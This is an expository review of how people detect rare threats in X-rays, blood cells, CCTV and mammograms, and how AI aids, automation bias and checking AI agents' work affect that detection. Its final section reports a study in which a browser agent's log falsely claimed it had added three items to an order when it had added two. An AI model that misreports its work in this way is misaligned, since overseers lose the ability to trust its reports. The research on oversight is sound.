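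The second correction worked because the averages were too low. Of the cells that nine people rated, on average, as about 29 to 43% likely to be blasts, roughly three quarters were blasts. Raising these averages moved many blasts but few harmless cells over the 50% threshold. A platform could have got the same yes/no labels by lowering the threshold, since the correction doesn't change which cells rank highest. But the correction also gives people a probability they can use without adjusting it.

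The errors also carried over to neural networks trained on the yes/no votes. These networks missed 24% of blasts in new images, compared with 28% in the votes themselves. Networks trained on the fully corrected labels missed the fewest.

Both corrections depend on having enough known cases. A set of 1,000 images with known answers includes 200 blasts at 20% prevalence, but it would include only about three cancers at the 0.3% typical of breast screening, far too few to fit the formula. A screening program would have to add known cancers to the set and then adjust for their artificially high prevalence.

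## Ambiguous evidence and changing judgments of what counts as a threat

Balanced feedback and corrected probabilities depend on cases with known answers. Sometimes the answer is uncertain because the image doesn't show enough. An X-ray may show a knife end-on, as a short dark bar that could be a battery. In other cases the image is clear but it's hard to say what counts as a threat, as when a guard watches two men arguing outside a bar. A better image would identify the knife, but it might not settle whether the argument is a threat.

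### Angle, overlap and clutter

*The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analyzed 16,329 artificial threats that a large European airport inserted into its baggage X-rays. About 700 screeners judged the images during normal work. Whether they caught a threat depended most on what the object was and the angle it was seen from, and next on how much other items in the bag overlapped it. Dark, dense areas in the bag had a small effect, while clutter and bag size had no detectable effect.

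A more controlled test gave similar results. In *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance* (Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger, 2008), 90 screeners judged 1,024 bags, each shown once with a threat and once without. The 64 threats appeared both from the front and turned by 85 degrees, with either little or a lot of overlap. Image properties explained 68% of the variation in sensitivity (d′) between images.

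That percentage is partly circular. The researchers measured the difficulty of a view by how poorly screeners did with the same object at the same angle in other bags, not by the geometry of the view, so they were partly using misses to predict misses. The overlap measure doesn't have this problem, because a computer calculates it from the pixels.

The difficulty of the view mattered much less for homemade bombs than for guns and knives. A gun seen from the front of the barrel loses its familiar outline, but homemade bombs have no standard outline. Screeners who had spent more hours on the training software were much better at detecting homemade bombs, with a correlation of 0.84 between d′ and the logarithm of training hours. But the screeners took the test in the same software, and those who trained more may also have been more motivated.

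The weak effect of clutter is surprising, and Schwaninger and colleagues suspect that their formula, which measures fine detail in the image, may not capture clutter properly. When they combined clutter and dark areas into one measure of complexity, it had a large effect. Donnelly and colleagues' experiments on overlapping objects also suggest that crowding harms both search and recognition. As overlap increased, people more often failed to look at the target, and more often failed to identify it when they did look at it.

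### What practice improves

*Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004) tested whether practice makes people better at finding a weapon or at recognizing it. Sixteen young adults without screening experience searched X-rays of cluttered bags for knives while a camera tracked their eyes. They completed five sessions of 300 bags each, with a knife in a fifth of the bags, and got feedback after each answer. The first four sessions used the same four knives, and the last used four new ones.

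| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives detected | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Knives looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Detected after a look | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Time to clear a harmless bag | 3.9 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |

Practice made people better at recognizing a knife they had looked at, but no more likely to look at it. The skill carried over only partly to new knives, so training on a few weapons does not fully prepare a screener for others.

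However, people nearly halved the time they spent on harmless bags. They may have become better at scanning and used that to finish sooner. If they had kept their original pace, they might have looked at more of the knives. The knives also always lay flat to the viewer, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice helps with difficult angles.

In medicine, practice does seem to improve scanning. McCarley and colleagues cite a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely than interns to look at the abnormal parts of a mammogram. Bodies have a regular structure that a radiologist can learn, while a knife can be anywhere in a suitcase.

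### Why a longer look may not help

The overlap measure compares the X-ray of a bag containing a threat with the X-ray of the same bag without it, pixel by pixel. An object so dense that no X-rays pass through it appears black, and a small knife behind it may not change the image at all. When the two images are identical, screeners will reject them equally often, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate and d′ is zero. A screener can catch the knife only by also rejecting every harmless bag that looks the same.

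Most images are less extreme. Donnelly and colleagues point out that transparent overlap obscures information without removing it, and people in their experiments took longer over such images. Here extra time can help, but only up to a point. Suppose the evidence varies for two reasons: differences between the images themselves, with variance σ²ᵢ, and random noise in the observer, with variance σ²ₒ. If D is the distance between the averages for dangerous and harmless images, and the observer takes *n* independent looks and averages them, then

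d′ = D / √(σ²ᵢ + σ²ₒ / n)

More looks average out the observer's noise but do not change the differences between images. If D is 2 and both variances are 0.5, d′ is 2 after one look and 2.5 after four, and it cannot exceed 2.8 however many looks the observer takes. With a neutral criterion, the miss rate is 16% after one look and 10% after four, and it cannot fall below 8%.

To do better, the screener needs new information. Schwaninger and colleagues recommend machines that show the bag from several angles, stronger X-rays, and a "dark alarm" that sends a bag to a hand search when too much of the image is black. CASRA (2020), a security research center, expects that three-dimensional images that screeners can rotate may remove the effects of angle and overlap. But Donnelly and colleagues caution that a screener who scrolls through such an image in slices may follow one suspicious shape and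 miss another that appears later. Anyone checking plausible but faulty AI output also needs new information if the evidence that would expose the fault is missing from the screen.

### Experts who disagree about the same image

Medical experts can look at the same image and reach different conclusions. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) used 748 pictures of white blood cells that three specialists in blood disease had classified as cancerous "blast" cells or not. All three agreed on 547 of them, or 73%. In each split decision, two of the three possible pairs disagreed, so a pair of specialists disagreed on about 18% of the cells on average. The collection may have contained more difficult cells than laboratories normally receive.

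Some disagreement arises because specialists require different amounts of evidence, as the radiologists Garland studied in the 1940s did. If that were the only cause, the other specialists would agree with nearly every blast the strictest one identified. But specialists can also see different things in the same cell, and asking one of them to be more or less strict would not resolve that disagreement.

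This complicates the measurement of misses. In the experiment that followed, 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists, classified 80% of the cells correctly, compared with 68% for novices. The answer counted as correct was based on the three specialists' average rating. If a professional called a disputed cell harmless and the average put it among the blasts, that counted as a miss, even though one of the specialists may have agreed with the professional. Where a biopsy or the patient's later history can settle the matter, it is a better standard than an average of specialists' ratings.

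### Judging intent from video

People watching CCTV often have to spot a threat before it happens. In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko and colleagues tested how well people could predict behavior from CCTV footage. Gestures and body position gave useful clues, and untrained viewers did about as well as experts. But most of the experts were men, and a follow-up experiment left open the possibility that women are better at this task. If they are, that difference could have hidden a benefit of experience.

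Later studies have found at most a small advantage for trained viewers. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* describes a study in which 30 police officers and 30 members of the public watched short clips of real footage that stopped before any crime took place. The officers were right 55.7% of the time and the public 49.6%. The officers were also faster to identify the clips that led to a crime.

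The same review describes experiments by Sweet and colleagues in which police officers and students watched acted videos of people carrying hidden objects. Both groups were somewhat better than chance at telling whether a person had a concealed handgun. In another experiment, they had to choose which of two people had an unstable device in a backpack, and they were right 50% of the time (95% confidence interval 47 to 53%). Reluctance to raise an alarm can't explain this result, because they had to pick someone. Either the videos contained no useful sign of the device, or neither group knew what to look for.

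Trained operators watch differently from novices. *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice* reports that experienced and inexperienced viewers look in different places. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* tested 11 operators from Manchester's control room on 80 one-minute clips. Its lead author, Christina Howard, says in the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* that operators seem to choose to process more of the scene before judging it, to reduce ambiguity. Waiting makes sense with live video because more evidence keeps arriving, but it leaves less time to prevent a crime.

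Understanding how people in a scene relate to each other may matter more than watching any one person. *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour* (2011) found that viewers who predicted crime more accurately were more aware of which people seemed to belong together. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching operators to look for groups would improve their predictions.

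Tests using single clips may also not measure the skill that operators use most, which is deciding which camera to watch. *Looking for trouble* cites a survey of 11 control rooms where each operator was responsible for between 27 and 520 cameras. An operator who is no better than a student at interpreting one clip may still be much better at choosing among cameras.

### Prevalence-induced concept change

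If people have no fixed standard for a threat, their judgment may depend on what else they have seen recently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 students a series of 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the person was a threat. The researchers had blended very threatening faces with unthreatening ones to make 60 faces that changed gradually from one to the other. Half of the first 200 faces shown came from the more threatening end of this range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6%.

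As threatening faces became rarer, these students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. Students who kept seeing an even mix did not change their judgments. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. It also occurred when 84 students reviewed proposals for experiments as an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

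The researchers used colored dots to test whether people could resist the change. As blue dots became rarer, people called more purple dots blue, even when the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become less common. Telling people to stay consistent didn't prevent the change either. The change was apparently weaker, but still present, when the five most consistent participants could win $10 each. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

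Levari and colleagues favor the explanation that people judge each item by comparison with the others around it. After a long run of mild faces, a slightly stern one stands out. If so, a guard would miss fewer borderline threats but raise more false alarms about harmless people. The number of reported threats could then stay high even as real threats declined. However, the experiments can't show how accurate people were, because they measured a face's threat level by other people's ratings rather than by any real danger.

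### Why rarity can have opposite effects

In the low-prevalence effect, by contrast, people report rare targets less readily. Feedback on whether their answers were right seems to explain much of the difference. In an earlier colored-dot experiment by Lyu's group, people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it when they got feedback after every answer.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) tested how target rarity and feedback affect visual search. People looked for a T among Ls, and a T appeared in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare and stopped searching sooner on displays without one. For the 98 who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses or search time, but it increased false alarms.

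An example shows why feedback could matter this much. Suppose an observer catches 84% of threats and raises false alarms on 16% of harmless items, and both rates stay the same as threats become rarer. The results per 100 items would be roughly as follows.

| Items that are threats | Misses | False alarms | Items called threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| 20 | 3 | 13 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 15 | 20 |

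When threats become rarer, an observer who gets feedback finds that most errors are now false alarms, and can reduce them by requiring stronger evidence before reporting a threat. An observer without feedback knows only that they are reporting fewer threats. This could be because threats are rarer or because they are missing them, and an observer who suspects they are missing threats will start reporting more.

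The 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports a role for feedback in visual search. The conservative shift was 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments that gave feedback after every answer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be very small. The experiments also differed in ways other than feedback. Only two of the analysis's 24 tests of possible influences were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone. Still, feedback was the influence the researchers had set out to test, and direct experiments support the same conclusion.

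Feedback only partly explains whether people widen a category when examples of it become rarer. In Lyu and colleagues' blood cell experiment, blasts fell from 50% to 20% of the images. Professionals and novices both became more conservative when they received feedback, though professionals changed less, and neither group changed significantly without it. *How one block of trials influences the next* found only weak evidence that people widened the category when they judged skin lesions without feedback. The widening is most reliable for things like shades of blue, which have no agreed boundary.

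People can also know that threats are rare without getting feedback. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory got no immediate feedback in the clinic, but they knew that few women had cancer. In Lyu's experiment, professionals who started without feedback were already conservative when half the cells were blasts, perhaps because they were used to seeing fewer blasts. Feedback is one way people form a belief about how common threats are, and that belief probably matters more than the feedback itself.

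Such beliefs can persist after conditions change. Professionals and novices who had received feedback as blasts became rare remained conservative in the next part of the experiment, when half the cells were blasts again and there was no feedback. An employer who moves screeners from a quiet checkpoint to a riskier one therefore can't assume they will adjust on their own.

Real screeners can get feedback only on selected cases, such as inserted threats, and which errors the feedback emphasizes affects their judgments. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare.

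### How hindsight makes a miss look obvious

Investigators who review an image after an attack or a late diagnosis often see the threat at once. Their task is easier than the observer's was, though they may conclude that the observer was careless. In the CCTV experiment with the parcel and the pirate, most participants failed to report the woman accurately, but everyone who was looking for her found her.

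Knowing where to look also leaves fewer chances for error. Suppose a scan has 100 places to check, and each harmless place independently has a 1% chance of looking suspicious. A reader then has a 63% chance of finding at least one suspicious-looking place in a healthy patient, and has to require stronger evidence before reporting disease to avoid frequent false alarms. An investigator who knows the location checks only one place, so they can treat even a faint shadow there as a sign of disease.

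Investigators, who know that the missed case was a threat, also don't see the harmless cases that looked just like it. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2, 1% of bags contain a weapon, and the screener misses a weapon that produced evidence exactly midway between the averages for harmless and dangerous bags. Evidence at that level is equally likely from either type of bag, so the chance of a weapon was still 1% when the screener cleared the bag. To catch this weapon by rejecting every bag that looked at least as suspicious, the screener would have had to stop about 1,570 harmless bags in every 10,000 bags screened.

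A fairer review would mix the missed image with ordinary ones and show them to colleagues who don't know the outcome. If nearly all of them report the threat, the first observer probably made an avoidable mistake. If they split, the image was ambiguous. The laboratory session in the hospital study by Evans and colleagues came close to such a review, but it was easier than reading in the clinic. For a fair comparison, cancers would have to be about as rare as in the clinic, and the colleagues would have to think they were doing routine work.

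## Screening with AI assistance, 2007 to 2026

Hospitals and airports rarely have time for colleagues to check an image again. Since the late 1990s, software has provided a second check that takes less staff time. It finds threats that people miss, but it also changes where people look and how much evidence they need before reporting a threat.

### Computer-aided detection

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and within three years a tenth of American mammography facilities were using it. Joshua Fenton and colleagues analyzed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. With CAD, radiologists called back 32% more women for tests and 20% more had biopsies, according to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of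 Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health. Early detection did not clearly improve. The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician.

The main problem was false marks. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 marks on harmless tissue for every cancer the software marked. Dismissing a mark was nearly always correct, so radiologists had little reason to take any one mark seriously, and those who did called back more healthy women. Fenton's group estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis came with 156 false recalls. This tradeoff looks more like a shift to a more liberal criterion than an improvement in sensitivity.

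Some studies were more encouraging. In a 2008 study, CAD helped single readers find more cancers with only a small rise in recalls, according to *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two without it. The two arrangements found cancers at comparable rates, according to Kunar, Watson and colleagues' *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017). But Patterson and Kunar recount in *The message matters* (2024) that a large study of digital mammography later found no benefit from CAD. Newer systems, which use deep learning to find patterns in large sets of example images, have done much better.

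### Marks, second opinions and triage

When AI marks possible threats on images, observers still review every image, so the overall prevalence of threats stays the same. But a marked image is more likely than average to contain a threat, and an unmarked one less likely. Marks also draw attention to one part of the image and possibly away from the rest. Observers who trust the marks will require less evidence to report a threat in a marked image and more in an unmarked one.

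When AI gives a second opinion after a person has searched, it can't direct that first search, although someone who expects a backup may search less carefully. Targets are as common as before in the first search, but usually more common among the cases where the person and the AI disagree. In those cases, the person either keeps their first answer or accepts weaker evidence than before. Where two people normally read each image, AI can replace one of them, and another person settles disagreements.

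In *triage*, the software decides which cases people see, or how many people see each one. Prevalence rises in the cases that get the most human attention, which should make people search longer and report threats more readily. The effect may be small if the software removes few cases. Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the women from North American breast screening would raise prevalence only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

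Suppose that 10 of 10,000 bags contain a threat, and a tool flags 500 bags, including nine of those ten. Prevalence is 1.8% among flagged bags and about 0.01% among the rest. Suppose the screener has a d′ of 2 and considers a miss 999 times as serious as a false alarm, so a neutral criterion is best without the tool. The table uses the formula for the best criterion from the discussion of rare targets.

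| | Without the tool | Flagged bags | Unflagged bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Threats | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Best c | 0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 99% | 45% |
| Average number of misses | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 1,585 | 331 | 159 |

With the tool, the screener misses about 0.6 threats on average instead of 1.6 and raises a third as many false alarms. But the chance of catching the one threat the tool missed falls from 84% to 45%. It falls because the screener requires strong evidence before raising an alarm. This is the best policy when only one bag in 9,500 contains a threat, not carelessness.

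An airport could go further and clear all unflagged bags without human inspection. The screener would miss about 1.1 threats on average, still fewer than without the tool, and would examine 95% fewer bags. The reduction in misses depends on the screener becoming more willing to report threats. If c stayed at 0, the screener would miss 2.4, more than without the tool.

The example assumes that threats the tool misses are no harder for a person to spot than other threats. If the tool classifies an explosive as food and it also looks like food to the screener, the screener will catch it even less often than in the example.

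### When the aid is wrong

Kunar and Watson's group had 24 people without medical training search 5,000 mammograms each. The researchers had inserted a cancer into 100 of the images (2%). Sixty of the cancers had a red box in the right place, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. The researchers told participants that the box would usually be right but could miss a cancer.

Participants missed 5.6% of cancers when the aid put a box on the cancer, 14.8% when it put a box elsewhere and 25.8% when it showed no box. Weighted by how often each case occurred, the overall miss rate with the aid was about 11.5%, compared with 10.2% in a separate experiment without any aid, so the aid gave no overall benefit.

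People over-relied on the aid much more when cancers were rare. When half the images contained a cancer, they missed only 1.7% of the unmarked ones. In the 2% condition, an unmarked image had only a 0.5% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 6.4% for a marked image, so searching unmarked images less carefully made some sense. Missing marks did not consistently increase misses. When people had to look for several kinds of masses, they missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers, compared with 20.0% in an experiment without the aid.

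Radiologists also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Some of the wrong suggestions were too high, so the errors included false alarms as well as misses. The radiologists never rated mammograms without suggestions, so the study doesn't show how well they would have rated the same ones alone.

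Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI.

| People tested | Type of error | Correct advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
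|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (Kunar and colleagues) | Missed cancers | 5.6% | 14.8% (wrong place), 25.8% (no mark) | 10.2% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong ratings | 20.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong ratings | 18.7% | 75.2% | – |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Wrong ratings | 17.7% | 54.5% | – |
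| NHS readers (Taib and colleagues) | Missed cancers | – | 61% | 29% |

Automation bias can't explain all of Taib's results. When the AI wrongly marked healthy women, readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI and only 21% without it, whereas automation bias would have led them to raise more false alarms with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, where the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked the case unaided, and two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. The session with AI also always came second, and readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by then.

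An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), suggests that AI can also direct attention usefully. Radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and were better at telling which ones did when they had AI support. DOTmed reports that they also spent more time on areas with lesions when using AI. It quotes the lead author as saying that low AI scores appeared to reassure readers and let them move on faster. That saves time, but could lead a reader to miss a cancer if the low score is wrong.

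These experiments contained many more machine errors than real screening does. In Taib's set, the AI missed 35% of the cancers, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by 32 percentage points. Readers would have to gain 17 points on the remaining cancers to keep overall detection from falling. If the AI missed only 10%, with the same fall in detection of those cancers, a gain of less than 4 points would be enough. A system can therefore improve overall detection even if it makes people much worse at catching the cancers it misses.

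### Timing and wording

The effects of wrong advice depend partly on when people see it. In experiments with novices, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared computer-aided detection (CAD) marks shown with the mammogram to marks shown only after people gave a first answer. People who answered first missed 21% of cancers, while those who saw the marks immediately missed 29%, with no clear difference in false alarms. The FDA requires radiologists to examine the mammogram themselves before they see CAD marks.

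The gain came from cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was right, people who had already answered missed more cancers (11% against 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first judgment. Their second answer took only half a second on average, so they probably didn't search the image again. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study in which people looked at less of the image on the first pass when they knew that CAD would follow.

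Letting people choose whether to see the marks helped less than always showing them. People asked for the marks on 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared, but false alarms fell from 30% to 17%.

Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks with a written message beside the image. People still required more evidence to report a cancer when the software had not flagged one. The difference was greater when every image had a verdict, such as "Cancer Absent", than when a message appeared only for suspected cancers. An explicit all-clear seems to do more than the lack of a message to discourage people from searching.

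Telling people how accurate the software is may not help. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), about 600 people searched images for cancers using software that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of them. People who were told the figure missed as many cancers as those who were not, and raised more false alarms with the two less accurate versions. Perhaps they could not turn a general percentage into a decision about a particular image.

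General training in AI doesn't fully protect people either. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately faulty suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unmodified ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

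Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Some readers may be warier of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI as one from a radiologist. But more women were recalled when the AI read first, an estimated 20.8% compared with 16.8% when a radiologist did, at the cancer prevalence of ordinary screening.

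### Results from breast screening programs

The largest randomized test of AI in screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which included 105,934 women. In one group, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, all with access to the AI's findings. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, including the results for *interval cancers*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis that Sánchez describes.

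| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, though AI may do so.

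The higher hit rate needs careful interpretation because the trial calculated it as the share of cancers found at screening out of those plus interval cancers, which appear between screenings. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

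It is also unclear how well the single readers caught cancers the AI had scored low. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. If the same shares applied in Sweden, where about a tenth of examinations received the top score, about 5% of women with that score had cancer, compared with 0.2% of the others. A radiologist reading a low-scoring examination therefore has little reason to expect a cancer, and no second reader to catch a miss. MASAI's interval cancer rate suggests this did not make the program worse overall, but it doesn't measure how often the single reader corrected the AI.

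Routine screening has produced similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. Neither program assigned women to AI at random, so other differences may have contributed.

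Other programs have tested AI as an independent reader. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 NHS patients and had 22 readers settle 8,732 cases that needed a further decision. Replacing the second reader with AI was about as accurate as having two human readers and took less work. The people settling disagreements overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but because they required more evidence, they also overruled it on some women who later turned out to have cancer.

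A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD added AI as a third reader. The two radiologists judged each case before seeing the AI's results, so the AI couldn't bias their first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that a high AI score sent a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and that this worked better than the usual arrangement. However, adding AI this way saves no reading time.

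AI can also perform differently once a hospital starts using it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. The system found 54% of the cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader, and flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new cases differed from the earlier ones.

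A radiologist who sees one case at a time would have trouble noticing such a change. Sánchez gives the example of software used in hundreds of American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation later found that it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital therefore has to check how its software performs across many patients, including some the software did not flag.

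### Automated explosives detection at airports

Much less evidence has been published on airport screening. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) describes systems that mark possible explosives in X-ray images, and notes that only a few studies had examined automated aids for baggage screeners. Airports were then testing similar software for guns and knives. None of this work is comparable to MASAI, which followed women long enough to count cancers that screening had missed, because airports have no such follow-up.

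The mammography results may not apply to baggage screening. Sánchez suggests that AI aids help most when a person can easily check what the machine has flagged, as a radiologist can by looking at a marked spot. A screener can check a flagged gun the same way, but explosives can look like food on an X-ray, so checking an alarm for them may require a hand search or a chemical test.

Airports could use threat image projection to insert threats that the software leaves unmarked, then measure how often screeners find them. A hit rate based only on marked threats would mostly measure how well screeners respond to marks.

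### Performance without the aid

People who work with AI may also get worse at working without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes two randomized trials of software that marked possible growths on the live video. In one, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it. In the other, they found one in 29.1% of patients with it, compared with 20.3% without it.

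Budzyń and colleagues then compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced it. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If the software caused this decline, a center that lost access to it would find fewer adenomas than before adopting it. But the study did not assign patients at random. Once the software was available, doctors could have used it for some kinds of cases and not others, so the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before its introduction. Seasonal changes could also have contributed to the decline. Sánchez searched for such evidence in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured this effect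 directly.

Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively without them. If so, Bainbridge's remedy of regular work by hand might reverse the habit quickly. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never learn to find adenomas without it.

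## People checking the work of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An *AI agent* does a job itself, whereas software that marks a mammogram leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. Given a goal, the agent plans the steps, writes and runs code, edits files or operates a web browser, and returns a result. The person who assigned the job then has to catch any faults in the result.

### How the task differs from searching an image

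Faults in an agent's work have no typical appearance, whereas guns look enough alike that a screener can learn what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked people to check programs. The fault in one program was a single extra character that turned "less than" into "less than or equal to," so the program merged classes that took place back to back in the same room. The same symbol is correct in many other programs, so a checker can tell that it is wrong here only by comparing it with what this program is supposed to do.

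People who check an agent's work also depend on the agent's own account of it, which is often long and sometimes false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. In one run, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order, when it had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. Participants found the logs repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

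Programmers who check an AI agent's work also want the job finished. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, described giving up on reviews when they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information.

Checkers have one advantage over baggage screeners, who can't change what an X-ray shows. Checkers can create new evidence by running the program on an example of their own, if they think of the right one.

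### A coding agent with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a *silent defect*, meaning one that the automatic checks did not catch. In the other two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The code had to pass the checks before participants could move on, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

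Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they succeeded. The table shows how far they got.

| Outcome | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
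| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. These failures resemble the search errors of radiologists who never look at a nodule. In the last four failures, participants did notice the defect, which brings the number of cases in which they detected it to 32 of 71, or 45%.

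One program added up customers' charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved this defect, in an average of 6.1 minutes. Only one of 12 resolved the defect that merged back-to-back classes, although they spent 8.7 minutes on it, so more time is little help to someone who doesn't know what to test. Across all the tasks, participants spent 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, but the longer time includes making the repair.

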